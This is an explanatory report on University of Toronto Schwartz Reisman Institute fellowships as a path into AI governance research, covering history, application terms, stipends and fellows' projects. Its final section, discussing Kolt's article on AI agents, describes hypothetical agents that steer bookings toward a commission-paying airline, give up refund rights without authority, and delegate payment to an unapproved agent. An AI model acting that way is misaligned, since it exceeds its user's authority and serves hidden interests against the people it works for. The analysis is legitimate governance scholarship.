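# Schwartz Reisman Institute Fellowships at the University of Toronto as a Path into AI Governance Research

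## What is the Schwartz Reisman Institute?

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI) is a research institute at the University of Toronto. Its members study how advanced technologies, especially AI, affect society and how societies should govern them. The university created it in 2019 with part of a gift from the Canadian business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. Each year SRI gives about fifteen of the university's graduate students a one-year fellowship with a small stipend. It also hosts postdoctoral fellows, who have finished a PhD and hold a temporary research post, usually under one of its professors. Someone who hopes to work on AI governance might consider either fellowship.

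AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and practices that shape how people build and use AI, and also the study of them. It includes statutes that require companies to report accidents and developers' internal rules that a new model must pass certain tests before release. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Most work on it is technical. Developers usually cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on something they can measure, such as approval from human reviewers, and the system may learn to win approval without doing what the reviewers wanted. The two subjects often overlap because a regulator who requires a system to be safe needs a way to check, and a good test achieves little unless companies have a reason to run it. People at SRI also use the term AI safety, which is looser and covers alignment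 as well as resistance to attack and misuse.

### The 2019 gift

The university announced the C$100 million gift, the largest in its history, on 25 March 2019. Times Higher Education's *Toronto gets record gift to study artificial intelligence* (2019) valued it at about £57 million at the time. According to the University of Toronto's *$100-million gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman will power Canadian Innovation* (2019), the money would help build a 750,000-square-foot complex in downtown Toronto and support the launch of the institute. The announcement does not specify how much went to each. Given the size of the complex, the institute's share was probably much smaller than the building's, so the C$100 million is a poor guide to SRI's budget.

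The complex, now called the Schwartz Reisman Innovation Campus, is easy to confuse with the institute because both carry the donors' names. The campus is real estate, and its occupants include SRI, start-ups and other companies. SRI launched in June 2019, according to the University of Toronto's *University breaks ground on the Schwartz Reisman Innovation Centre*, five months before construction began. The university finished the first tower in 2023, according to its *Founding Donors*, and has planned a second, larger one for biomedical laboratories.

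The Vector Institute, also in the first tower, is a separate organisation for machine learning research, and an SRI fellowship is not a Vector post. The two institutes have many people in common, and their researchers run a monthly AI safety discussion group with the university's computer science department.

### From regulation to AI safety

SRI's first director was Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and of strategic management. She also held the Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society, an endowed post that the university originally tied to the directorship.

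The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021) focuses mainly on law and regulation. It argues that governments built their legal and regulatory systems for the industrial economy of the twentieth century, and that these systems cannot keep up with the speed, complexity and global reach of AI. The plan covers how to build the technical, legal and regulatory infrastructure that would keep AI in line with human goals and values. It notes that carmakers must fit seatbelts, but no comparable rule requires developers to use algorithms designed for fairness. The plan also covers how to stop existing rules from blocking useful AI. Its main example is health data, where agreements to share records can take months or years to negotiate and often fail.

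The plan's discussion of social media best shows what "regulatory infrastructure" means in practice. Courts cannot deal one by one with millions of harmful posts, so somebody has to build software that filters them. The platforms already build such software, but to suit their own commercial interests and mostly out of public view. SRI proposed that independent organisations should build it too, under democratic oversight, and that researchers should work out which regulatory regimes would make this worth investing in. A related idea was the "regulatory market", in which private firms with technical expertise sell certification and auditing services and answer to government for the results. Regulatory innovation was one of four objectives, alongside interdisciplinary research, the founding of new research fields, and "AI for social good", meaning uses of AI that help groups the market serves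 badly.

Hadfield stepped down as director at the end of 2023. Kelly Lyons served as interim director until David Lie, a professor of computer engineering, began a four-year term on 1 July 2024 that ends in mid-2028. At the same time, the university named two computer scientists, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, as Schwartz Reisman Chairs for five years. The university's news release, *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, gives no year, but the institute's *Who We Are* lists both chairs as running from 2024 to 2029.

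Lie is known for computer security research that led to processors able to shield a program's data from the rest of the machine. On taking the job, Lie told the University of Toronto that a top priority was to make SRI and the university the main place in Canada, and perhaps in the world, for AI safety research and discussion. Grosse works on the safety and alignment of deep learning systems. Duvenaud works on tests for dangerous capabilities and on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Both were working at the AI company Anthropic when the university appointed them. Duvenaud has since finished a long sabbatical there, while Grosse remains on its alignment staff. These ties give a fellow interested in alignment an unusually close connection to a leading AI laboratory. They also mean that one of SRI's two chairs works for a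 company that AI governance is supposed to oversee, which is relevant to a fellow writing about regulation of such companies.

The agenda changed less than the change of leadership suggests. The 2021 plan already mentioned aligning AI with human values, and the AI safety discussion group has met since that year. Lie had been a research lead under Hadfield, working with the law professor Lisa Austin on privacy and data-sharing. But Hadfield, a legal scholar, no longer sets the direction. A security engineer and two machine-learning researchers now hold the posts she once held alone.

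The Schwartz Reisman Institute's current strategic plan, for 2025–28, centres on safe AI systems, data integrity and the social impacts of technology. The summary in the institute's *What's Happening* adds two aims, turning research into policy and leading internationally in AI governance. Governance therefore remains part of the plan, though it is not one of the three main themes.

Current projects give a better sense of the mix, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Research* describes several:

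- Lie leads a C$5.6 million project on AI security, with 19 researchers at four Canadian universities. A federal science funder and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, pay for it jointly. Its premise is that a weakness in the data carries through into training and then into use, so that no single check at one stage will catch it. The work runs from training methods to procedures that organisations can follow to comply with rules.
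- Duvenaud leads a workshop series on what economies, culture and government might look like after AGI, supposing that people can control it. The third workshop took place in Berkeley in spring 2026.
- Anna Su convenes a network on AI and human rights, whose members come from law, the social sciences, civil society and government. One of its topics is whether an AI system could ever have a claim to legal personhood.

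A student of regulation could find a place in any of these, though in the first the company would be mostly technical.

### Size and oversight

SRI now counts more than 180 Toronto researchers in its community, from over 65 faculties and departments and 28 disciplines. Most hold posts elsewhere in the university and take part in SRI's work, so the figure is not a staff count. The donor agreement set a target of 50 affiliated scholars by the institute's tenth year, up from 25 at the start. SRI seems to have passed that target easily, although the two counts may use different definitions.

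The same agreement set targets for publications (50 papers and a book each year within three years), outside grants, courses and event attendance. At least ten of the yearly papers had to pair a scholar from the humanities or social sciences with one from the sciences, which helps explain why SRI cares so much about interdisciplinary work when it chooses fellows. None of the targets concerns what students and fellows go on to do, though SRI may well track that itself.

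Under the 2021 plan, a Council of Deans made up of senior university officers and the heads of faculties appoints the director and approves strategy and budget. Outsiders have an advisory role. The Schwartz Reisman Institute announced a first Advisory Board of eleven members, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Advisory Board* lists the members for 2024–26, who still included Hinton, along with Heather Reisman and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In autumn 2026, SRI appointed a new Advisory Board and its first Scientific Advisory Committee to help carry out the 2025–28 plan. Their members come from AI research, law, philosophy, public policy and industry. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is now also SRI's strategic advisor.

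### Policy work in 2026

SRI's clearest piece of policy work in 2026 was a submission to the Canadian government. From 23 July to 23 September the federal industry department ran a public consultation on AI transparency. The department's notice, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), sets out five areas where the government might act:

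- detecting AI-generated content
- letting people know when they are dealing with an AI system
- making information about AI systems easier to find and compare
- tracking serious incidents
- tracking what AI agents do, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own

SRI responded with nine recommendations, drawing on the work of 20 affiliated researchers in computer science, law, psychology, economics and philosophy. According to the institute's *What's Happening*, its central argument was that governments should treat transparency as information infrastructure. This is close to the language of the 2021 plan, which suggests that SRI kept Hadfield's framing of the problem after her term ended.

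In 2026, members of SRI's leadership and some of its affiliates also signed an open letter on cybersecurity, which had over 400 signatories, including academics from more than 30 countries. The letter called for immediate changes in how companies develop, test and deploy AI, to prevent incidents that could threaten critical infrastructure. SRI publicised a proposal by the Toronto researcher Nicolas Papernot that universities examine powerful new models for cybersecurity threats before companies release them.

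Submissions and letters are evidence that SRI takes part in policy debates, but much weaker evidence that it changes policy. The 2021 plan had a more demanding measure, the number of governance mechanisms inspired by SRI's work that governments, companies or civil society groups had implemented or piloted after five to seven years. That period is only now ending. For now, SRI's best access to government is probably through individuals. Lie and Duvenaud sit on the industry department's advisory group on safe and secure AI, and Sheila McIlraith, SRI's associate director, sits on the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

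### Who counts as a fellow

SRI calls both doctoral students and people with decades of experience "fellows". The security expert Bruce Schneier was a visiting senior policy fellow in 2025–26, jointly with the university's Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy. For 2026–27, SRI created the post of Global Fellow for Kaitlyn Regehr, an associate professor at University College London whose research contributed to the UK's Online Safety Act. Regehr will lead a public campaign on AI and digital literacy, with particular attention to children, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Kaitlyn Regehr appointed as inaugural SRI Global Fellow*.

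SRI's research leads are not called fellows, but they have more say in the institute's direction than most fellows do. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Research Leadership Team* described them as the institute's core intellectual leadership, responsible for drawing up its research agenda with the director. There were eight in 2025–26, all Toronto professors, according to the institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects*.

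| Appointment | Who holds it | Term and role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate fellow | Toronto graduate student, usually doctoral | One year, with a C$7,500 stipend |
| Postdoctoral fellow | Researcher with a PhD | Temporary post, usually under an SRI professor |
| Faculty fellow | Toronto professor | Two-year award for a project |
| Faculty affiliate | Professor, at Toronto or elsewhere | Member of SRI's research community |
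| Research lead | Toronto professor | Directs an SRI research project |
| Schwartz Reisman Chair | Senior researcher | Five-year endowed post |
| Visiting senior policy fellow | Established outside expert | Schneier, for 2025–26 |
| Global Fellow | Established scholar from another university | Regehr, for 2026–27 |

Only the graduate and postdoctoral fellowships suit someone at the start of a research career. When SRI reports that a fellow has testified to a parliament or shaped a law, that fellow may well be a senior visitor, whose record doesn't indicate what a student can expect from a year there.

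## How do the graduate and postdoctoral fellowships work?

The graduate fellowship is a yearly competition for current University of Toronto students. Fellows receive a small sum of money and take on some duties alongside their degree. A postdoctoral fellowship is a full-time job, usually available only when a particular professor or partner organisation has a post to fill.

### Who can apply for the graduate fellowship

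Applicants must be full-time graduate students at one of the university's three campuses. They can come from any discipline and any country. They need not live in Toronto, according to the institute's *2024 call for Schwartz Reisman faculty and graduate fellowships now open*. Postdoctoral researchers and students at other universities cannot apply. A fellow may have collaborators elsewhere, but they don't receive the money or the title.

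The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Get Involved* describes fellows as mainly PhD students but encourages "exceptional" master's students to apply too. The institute appointed 16 graduate fellows for 2023–24, one above its usual limit, and 15 in each of the next two years. Master's students' chances look poor, since all 46 fellows were working on doctorates, according to their published profiles. The institute does not appear to publish application numbers, so outsiders can't work out the acceptance rate or tell whether master's students are rejected or rarely apply.

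### The application

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Call for 2024–2025 Schwartz Reisman Graduate Fellows* requires applicants to fill in an online form and attach a research statement, a CV, an official or unofficial transcript, and up to three samples of their writing or research. Students without publications can send drafts, papers under review or work they wrote with others. A referee must separately send a letter of at most 300 words by the application deadline.

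The research statement has three required parts. Applicants first describe their research in about 750 words, then explain how it fits SRI's priorities in about 500. The third part, also about 500 words, covers how they would work with people from other disciplines and why this is a good point in their degree to join SRI. They can add a fourth part of about 500 words on diversity, equity and inclusion in the project.

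SRI judges applications on five criteria:

- the quality of the research proposal
- its fit with SRI's goals and priorities
- the applicant's promise as a scholar
- how well the applicant could work with people from other fields
- diversity of perspective

The call gives no weights for the selection criteria. But more than half of the required words in the application (1,000 of 1,750) are about fit with SRI and with other disciplines, so a good thesis proposal is probably not enough on its own. SRI also considers the cohort as a whole, and in 2024 it aimed to balance cohesiveness, collaborative potential and several kinds of diversity. Two strong proposals on AI auditing might therefore compete more with each other than with a proposal on medical data.

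In 2024, SRI referred applicants to its 2021–24 strategic plan. Anyone applying now should use the 2025–28 plan, which puts more emphasis on safe AI systems. For example, a law student who studies incident reporting could present it as a way for regulators to learn which AI systems are unsafe.

Applicants don't need a supervisor from the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI). Of the 15 fellows SRI announced for 2025–26, seven had a supervisor it identified as an SRI researcher, including one student of its director, David Lie. This could reflect an advantage in selection or, equally, the size of SRI's research community, since its members' students are presumably more likely to hear about the fellowship. Without application numbers, there is no way to tell these explanations apart.

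### What fellows do during the year

The 2024–25 terms required each fellow to:

- take part in a weekly meeting of the cohort
- attend SRI's weekly seminars and other research events
- help plan and run a workshop in the spring
- engage with other fellows, research leads and faculty affiliates
- produce at least one piece for the public, such as a blog post, op-ed or interview, with help from SRI's communications staff
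- submit a final report by 30 April

Fellows from different departments organise the workshop together around a common theme, so a philosopher and a computer scientist have to find a subject they can both say something about. The public piece is a much smaller task and gives the fellow something written for readers outside the university.

For most doctoral students, the main drawback is the time it takes. If the weekly meeting and the seminar each take an hour a week, they add up to 60 hours over thirty weeks, before any work on the workshop. Students who live outside Toronto are eligible, but the terms don't mention remote attendance, so they should ask about it before applying.

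### How the terms have changed

| Fellowship year | Deadline | Stipend | Graduate fellows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–22 | 25 June 2021 | C$7,500 | Up to 15 offered |
| 2024–25 | 4 February 2024 | C$7,500 | 15 appointed |
| 2025–26 | 9 February 2025 | C$7,500 | 15 appointed |
| 2026–27 | 8 February 2026 | C$7,500 | 15 appointed |

The programme has changed little. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Call for 2021-2022 Graduate Fellows* has almost the same duties and criteria as the call three years later. In 2021 SRI did not ask for a transcript, but it did ask applicants about building communities, academic or otherwise, a question it later dropped. It also asked fellows to attend seminars "whenever possible", a qualifier missing from the 2024–25 terms. The fellowship year moved from September–August to July–June, and students now have to apply about five months before it begins, compared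 with about two months in 2021.

The University of Toronto's *Call for 2025 Schwartz Reisman Institute Graduate Fellowships* and the University of Toronto School of Graduate Studies' *Call for 2026 Schwartz Reisman Fellowships* both mention an opportunity to renew as an affiliate after the year ends. The 2024–25 call does not, and neither of the newer calls mentions further money. This affiliate role is presumably not part of the faculty affiliate programme, which requires a faculty appointment. A fellow who wants to stay involved should ask what the role includes.

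The university's notices for 2026 confirm the stipend and the one-year term but do not list duties or selection criteria. Because little changed in earlier years, the 2024–25 terms are a reasonable guide to both, but applicants should check them against the new call.

### What the stipend is worth

The C$7,500 comes to C$625 a month over a year, which supplements a doctoral student's income but is far too little to replace it. SRI pays the money as a stipend if that helps the fellow's research, and can otherwise reimburse expenses such as data collection, computing, payments to research participants and some travel. The 2024–25 call doesn't address whether a department may cut a student's other funding in response, so that is also worth asking about.

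The amount, C$7,500, has not changed since at least 2021. Five years of inflation at 2%, the Bank of Canada's target, would reduce its value to about C$6,800 in 2021 dollars. The actual loss is larger because Canadian inflation was well above the target in 2022.

The University of Toronto has at least one similar award that pays more. The Connaught PhDs for Public Impact Fellowship gives 15 doctoral students C$12,500 each, according to the School of Graduate Studies' *Call for applications* for 2026–27. Its fellows also meet as a cohort, and each completes a project that shares scholarship with the public. A student may be able to hold both awards at different times. Mathew Iantorno, who studies automation in shops, had a Connaught fellowship in 2024–25 and an SRI fellowship the following year.

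The Schwartz Reisman Institute spends C$112,500 a year on fifteen stipends. By 2024 it had awarded fellowships worth over C$1 million in total to more than 100 Toronto researchers. Both totals include faculty fellows, so they overstate the support for students. The two graduate cohorts since then should bring the number of recipients to more than 130.

### The 2027 competition

The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) planned to launch its next call in November 2026, but the call had not appeared among the latest items on its news page by 22 November. It may have opened since. A short delay would not be surprising, since the University of Toronto's *2026 Schwartz Reisman Institute Graduate Fellows* (2025) advertised the previous round on 22 December 2025, about seven weeks before the deadline. The last three deadlines fell between 4 and 9 February, so early February 2027 is a sensible guess for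 the next one.

### How people get postdoctoral posts

Postdoctoral fellows come to SRI by several routes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New cohort of SRI faculty affiliates and postdocs announced for 2025* introduces three, and describes only one of them as a postdoctoral fellow at SRI itself:

- Ilya Grishchenko, who works on finding security flaws in software automatically, joined SRI under Lie.
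- Jessica Hall, a philosopher of computing, had a post at the university's Institute for the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology. Hall worked with the research group of Karina Vold, an SRI research lead.
- Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian had a post at the Vector Institute, the separate machine learning organisation. Subramanian studied how several AI systems learn alongside one another, under Pascal Poupart and SRI's associate director, Sheila McIlraith.

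The announcement does not identify who paid them. SRI already had three other postdoctoral fellows, two of whom also held appointments elsewhere. Toryn Klassen, who helps run the AI safety discussion group, held a joint appointment with the computer science department and Vector.

Such an arrangement can begin with a job advertisement. In March 2024 the university's Computational Social Science Lab, which uses large datasets to study online behaviour, advertised for a postdoctoral fellow to work on the social effects of AI, including bias, polarisation and misinformation. The University of Toronto's *Postdoctoral Fellow* (2024) names the university as the employer and two computer scientists, Richard Zemel of Columbia University and Ashton Anderson of Toronto, as supervisors. The job ran until September 2025, with a possible extension, and required a PhD in computer science or a closely related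 field. Applicants had less than four weeks to apply.

That advertisement lists SRI as one of three organisations the successful candidate could join as an affiliate, so someone could have become affiliated with SRI without applying to it. The advertisement does not state a salary or name a funder.

SRI has also advertised posts in its own name. SRI's *We’re hiring! Join SRI as a postdoctoral fellow in computational behavioural modeling* advertised a post starting in August 2020, and its *SRI announces postdoctoral research fellowship to explore human normative systems* advertised one starting in September 2023. Both were one-year posts, with possible renewal, in the research programme of Gillian Hadfield, then SRI's director. The programme studied how groups come to treat some actions as acceptable and others as unacceptable, and how they enforce these norms. Candidates brought their own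 research agenda, but it had to fit this subject and ideally use formal models of why people comply with norms or punish those who break them. So even these posts gave a postdoctoral fellow much less freedom over the topic than a graduate fellow has.

SRI does not seem to have advertised another post like this in 2025 or 2026. It currently lists ways to join for graduate students, Toronto professors and visiting academics, but none for postdoctoral researchers. New posts can still appear when one of its professors wins a grant.

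The best guide to postdoctoral pay is a similar job outside SRI. The Centre for Ethics' *Postdoctoral Fellowship In Algorithm Bias* advertised a position for 2025–26 with Vold as one of two supervisors. It paid C$50,000, plus about C$10,400 for teaching a course, and was renewable for up to three years. The base salary is more than six times the graduate stipend, though pay in computer science may well differ. Candidates needed a recent PhD in philosophy or a related field. The job let a philosopher work with an SRI researcher on a question close to AI governance.

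### Where to start

A Toronto graduate student should look for the 2027 call now and ask a referee for a letter early. If the letter is late, the application is incomplete and SRI will not consider it.

A student at another university first needs admission to a full-time graduate degree at Toronto. SRI addresses its calls for applications to current students, so someone who arrives in September 2027 would probably have to wait until the February 2028 deadline to apply for a fellowship starting that summer. SRI's visiting schemes are not an alternative, because they require an academic appointment at another institution.

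Someone with a PhD, or close to finishing one, needs a supervisor with a funded post. The practical first step is to ask an SRI researcher working on a similar problem whether there is money to hire, while also watching for advertisements from Toronto departments, the Centre for Ethics and the Vector Institute. SRI's weekly seminars are open to everyone, and anyone can join the mailing list for the monthly AI safety discussion group, so an outsider can meet some of these researchers before asking for a job.

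## What do fellows study, and how much of it concerns AI governance or alignment?

About one in five graduate fellows works mainly on AI governance or alignment. Roughly another quarter work on related subjects, such as algorithmic fairness, privacy or the law of digital technology. The rest mostly apply AI to a practical problem, often in medicine, or study how technology changes culture and work. These shares come from a count of 45 fellows across three cohorts, the first (2020–21) and the two most recent.

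### Home departments

| Home department | 2020–21 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Faculty of Information | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Electrical and computer engineering | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Health, pharmacy and biomedical engineering | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Law | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Psychology | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Criminology | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first column is based on the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Announcing the inaugural cohort of Schwartz Reisman faculty and graduate fellows*, and the last on its *Our Community*, which lists fifteen current graduate fellows without giving a year. These fellows are almost certainly the 2026–27 cohort, because SRI has announced fifteen fellows for that year and eleven of the 2025–26 fellows now appear as affiliates further down the same list.

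About a third of the fellows in each cohort study computer science. Three fellows came from law in the first year, none in 2025–26 and one in 2026–27. Three cohorts are too few to tell whether this drop is connected to Gillian Hadfield's departure as director. Fellows in other departments may also have legal training. Adebukola Shonibare, a criminology student in the 2025–26 cohort, has a law degree and two master's degrees in law. She is building an AI tool that helps survivors of sexual assault document their testimony and connect it to relevant law.

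Five of the fifteen 2025–26 fellows worked on health, though only David-Dan Nguyen, who studies prostate cancer screening, came from a health department. Mai Ali worked on predicting mental illness in young people, Michael Cooper on waiting lists for liver transplants, Congyu Fang on sharing medical data privately, and Rachel Katz on AI in psychotherapy. Human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, is also common. Three of the 2026–27 fellows list it as an interest, and Suhyeon Yoo, a 2025–26 fellow, built a tool that helps translate song lyrics into sign language.

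### How many work on governance or alignment?

A fellow counts here as working on AI governance or alignment if their main subject is how to steer AI through law, institutions, standards or audits, or how to make AI systems follow human values or legal requirements. Fellows are borderline if they work mainly on narrower questions about the fairness, privacy, ethics or safety of AI, or on rules for digital technology in general.

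| Cohort | Governance or alignment | Borderline | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020–21 | 3 (Creager, Kolt, Shvo) | 4 (Enman-Beech, Konikoff, Madras, Marinett) | 8 |
| 2025–26 | 4 (Li, Luo, Mahetaji, Lunjun Zhang) | 2 (Cookson, Fang) | 9 |
| 2026–27 | 3 (Germanò, Jit, Tracy Zhang) | 5 (Kucheruk, Lee, Meikle, Postill, Rong) | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 24 |

The 2026–27 row is the least certain because SRI's list gives only keywords for each fellow, not a project. Dariia Kucheruk and Gemma Postill are borderline because they list AI governance among mostly medical or technical interests. Marco Germanò, the one law student, is easier to classify. He lists AI alignment and institutional design, and his speaker profile from OFA (2025), which held a symposium on open technology, describes research on regulating emerging technologies across borders and on how law governs open-source projects.

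Some of the earlier cases could also be classified differently. Matthew Marinett, a law student, was developing an accountability framework for companies that moderate online content. This is governance work and it involves AI companies, but its subject is online content. David Madras studied fairness in algorithmic decisions and how to involve people in designing the systems, which many researchers would call alignment. Reid McIlroy-Young wanted chess-playing AI to behave more like human players. His project is excluded because behaving like people is different from doing what they want.

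The ten clear cases divide about evenly between alignment and governance. Elliot Creager looked for ways to align AI systems with human values when people disagree about what behaviour is acceptable. Maayan Shvo asked whether a computer that could recognise people's emotions would be easier to align. Nanyu Luo, a psychology student, was adapting psychologists' methods of measuring ability and personality to test advanced AI for qualities such as fairness and empathy. In governance, Kaushar Mahetaji was studying how regional differences and dependence on infrastructure affect the development and regulation of open-source language models.

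A fellow who studies governance can expect only one or two others in the cohort to study it too. The weekly meetings may still help them learn how a computer scientist or a doctor thinks about AI, but they are a poor substitute for a governance research group.

### Three recent projects

SRI's profiles mostly describe research that fellows were already doing for their doctorates, so SRI deserves only part of the credit for it. The fellowship supports that work and introduces fellows to other disciplines.

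Lunjun Zhang, a 2025–26 fellow in computer science, works on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps make itself or its successor more capable, then the improved system repeats the process. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Zhang asks how language models can become better at acting on their own while staying aligned with human values. Errors can build up during this process. If a model trains its successor using its own judgement of good work, a small flaw in that judgement can pass into the next version, which then judges the one after it. People can check the early rounds, but checking gets harder as the systems improve and produce more than anyone can read.

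Kexin Li, in the same cohort, was working on a narrower problem that arises from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with some exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. Erasing data from a language model is harder than deleting a row from a database, because the model stores what it has learned across billions of numerical weights, and no single group of them corresponds to one person. The surest method is to remove the person's data from the training set and retrain the model from scratch, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Li develops "machine unlearning" methods, which adjust an existing model so that it loses the specific data and keeps its other abilities.

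Whether such methods work matters a good deal to regulators, because a model may stop repeating someone's address when asked directly but still reveal it when the question is worded differently. A regulator who accepted the first result as proof of erasure would not actually be enforcing the right to erasure. Among recent fellows' work, this is probably the best example of technical research that determines whether a law can achieve its purpose.

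Joshua Brecka, a philosophy student and 2024–25 fellow, falls outside the three cohorts in the count. Brecka (2026) lists a November 2024 talk at SRI called *On the Possibility of Trustworthy AI*. Whether AI can be trustworthy depends on a distinction that philosophers often draw between trust and reliance. People who rely on a clock are annoyed when it stops, but people who trust a friend feel betrayed when the friend lets them down, because they expected some goodwill or commitment. If trustworthiness requires something like goodwill, an AI system may be unable to have it however well it performs. The goal of policies that call for "trustworthy AI" would then be either reliable AI or trustworthy companies, which are very different things to regulate.

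### Noam Kolt on AI agents

Noam Kolt was one of the three law students in the first cohort. Two years before ChatGPT's release, his fellowship project was about auditing generative language models in law. These models could give legal help to people who cannot afford a lawyer, but nobody had studied their reliability closely enough to know whether this was safe.

Kolt's best-known article on AI agents, *Governing AI Agents*, appeared as a preprint in 2025, about four years after the fellowship, and the *Notre Dame Law Review* published the final version in 2026. The article can't be credited directly to the fellowship, though some of the contacts lasted. Kolt thanks Hadfield for comments on it, and the two co-wrote, with others, a 2024 paper in *Science* on regulating advanced artificial agents.

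*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) begins by distinguishing language models, which produce text such as an email on request, from AI agents, which take a goal, make a plan and carry it out using tools such as a web browser, with little human involvement. Its main example is a user telling an agent to turn US$100,000 into US$1 million within a few months by selling things online. The instruction leaves out important details, including which methods are acceptable, when the agent should check with the user, whether it may hand work to others, and who is liable if somebody gets hurt.

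People have always faced this difficulty when hiring other people. Economists call it the principal–agent problem. Someone who acts for you may not serve your interests when you cannot fully observe or specify what they do. The common law of agency, which courts developed over centuries, sets out what each side owes the other. Kolt uses the economics to identify problems and the law to find principles for addressing them.

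A simpler task than making a million dollars is enough to show how the analysis works. Suppose that a user asks an AI agent to book a flight from Toronto to Vancouver next Friday for under C$600. Kolt's article identifies four problems, and all of them can arise here:

- **Information asymmetry.** The agent has looked at fifty fares and the user sees one. The user can't easily tell whether it was the best.
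- **Authority.** The cheapest ticket is non-refundable. The user gave the agent a budget but did not say whether it could give up the right to a refund.
- **Loyalty.** The company that built the agent earns a commission from one airline, and the agent tends to choose that airline.
- **Delegation.** The agent passes the payment to a second AI agent, which the user has never heard of and did not approve.

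A customer who hires a human travel agent can monitor the agent's work, go to court, or offer incentives such as a bonus for a cheap fare. Kolt argues that these ordinary remedies may all fail with AI agents, because their decisions can be impossible to interpret and they act at a speed and scale that people cannot match.

In the flight example, a bonus cannot motivate software that has no use for money. The developer can train it to find low fares, but then has to specify everything else the customer cares about, which was the original problem. Watching every click would take the user as long as booking the ticket. A record of the clicks would help afterwards, though it might not show why the agent chose one airline over another. The user cannot sue the agent, which has no legal personality or assets, so a court has to decide whether the user, the developer or the airline bears the loss.

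Kolt therefore proposes three principles for designing and regulating AI agents. Inclusivity means that an agent should serve interests beyond its user's. For example, an agent that reserved seats on ten flights and cancelled nine at the last minute might suit its user well, at the expense of other passengers. Visibility means that people should be able to find out how agents work and what they are doing. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes an earlier framework for visibility, with an identification tag for each agent, real-time monitoring and activity logs. With tags, the airline could tell that an AI agent had made a booking and find out whose agent it was. Liability means clear rules about who is responsible for harm.

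Kolt argues that these principles need new technical and legal infrastructure, which SRI's 2021 strategic plan also called for.

### Is an AI agent really an agent?

The legal scholar Eliza Mik reviewed the article in November 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal in which academics recommend recent legal scholarship. Mik admires the article but doubts that its vocabulary fits, because AI agents are software and what looks like disloyalty may be a badly defined objective, a careless prompt or poor programming. Kolt treats agents as actors instead of tools, and Mik objects that the article does not settle when a tool becomes an actor. Its definition refers to "limited human involvement", which is a matter of degree. Companies need to know where the line is if crossing it brings different legal duties.

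Kolt does not appear to have answered the review in print, but the article contains part of an answer, as Mik acknowledges. It uses agency law to describe the problems of governing AI agents and does not claim that courts should apply that law directly to software. This seems enough to defend the analysis. A traveller who overpays because of a hidden commission has the same complaint whether lawyers call it disloyalty or a bad objective. The objection is much stronger against turning the article into a statute, which would have to define the systems it covers.

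Mik's doubts about visibility are harder to answer. Researchers may understand how language models work in general yet be unable to explain a particular decision, and Mik questions whether the average user would read technical information that a developer supplied about an agent. Tags and logs partly avoid the second problem, because airlines, regulators and courts could use them without the traveller reading anything. However, they record what an agent did but not why.

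It is also hard to say who an AI agent's principal is. In ordinary agency law, one person agrees to act for another, who keeps a right of control. An AI agent cannot agree to anything in that sense, and the user shares control with the companies that built it. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that each layer of control can bring in commercial or other preferences that conflict with the user's, and considers the analogy with human agents hard to sustain. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises a related argument by Christina Lee, a legal scholar at the University of San Diego, who calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a lasting but hidden influence over the agent and fit none of the law's existing categories. Courts therefore have no clear basis for imposing some of the duties that would protect users. Lee would rework duties such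 as loyalty to take account of developers.

Lee's point about the commission in the flight example is that the agent is acting for one of the parties behind it rather than for the traveller. A rule requiring the agent to be loyal would achieve little unless it also bound the developer. This seems to add to Kolt's account more than refute it, since Kolt's liability principle also has to reach the people behind the software.

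### From agency law to legal alignment

*AI Agents and the Law*, which appeared a few months after Kolt's preprint, also draws on agency law but has a more technical focus. It proposes using agency law to improve the training that aligns AI systems, so that agents behave better in relationships where one side depends on the other's good faith. It does not argue that AI agents should become legal persons.

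Kolt has since moved in a similar direction. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) has 17 authors from law, computer science and philosophy, including Hadfield. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes legal alignment as designing AI agents to follow legal rules and principles. A legally aligned agent would not break the law and would also carry out positive legal duties. The flight-booking agent, for example, would refuse to pay with a stolen card even if its user had asked only for the lowest price.

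Law is an attractive target for alignment because people disagree about values, while legal systems already have procedures for settling what their rules are and for changing them. But *Superintelligence and Law* gives three reasons why this approach may become harder as AI improves. Current methods already work poorly with today's agents and may not scale to faster and smarter ones. Existing law, written by and for people, may suit superhuman agents badly. And AI agents may come to help make and enforce law, and so shape the rules meant to constrain them.

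Even without superhuman AI, the law covers only part of what a user wants. No law forbids booking a traveller onto a flight with a nine-hour overnight layover, but a person would know to avoid this without being told.

Hadfield has worked on this gap too. In a 2018 paper with the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, she compared AI alignment to the economics of incomplete contracts. No contract can provide for every situation, but shared norms and common sense fill the gaps. *AI Agents and the Law* summarises the conclusion that AI agents may also need to learn norms and values, because their instructions will always be incomplete. It also notes that the comparison does not directly address agency law, which Kolt later added.

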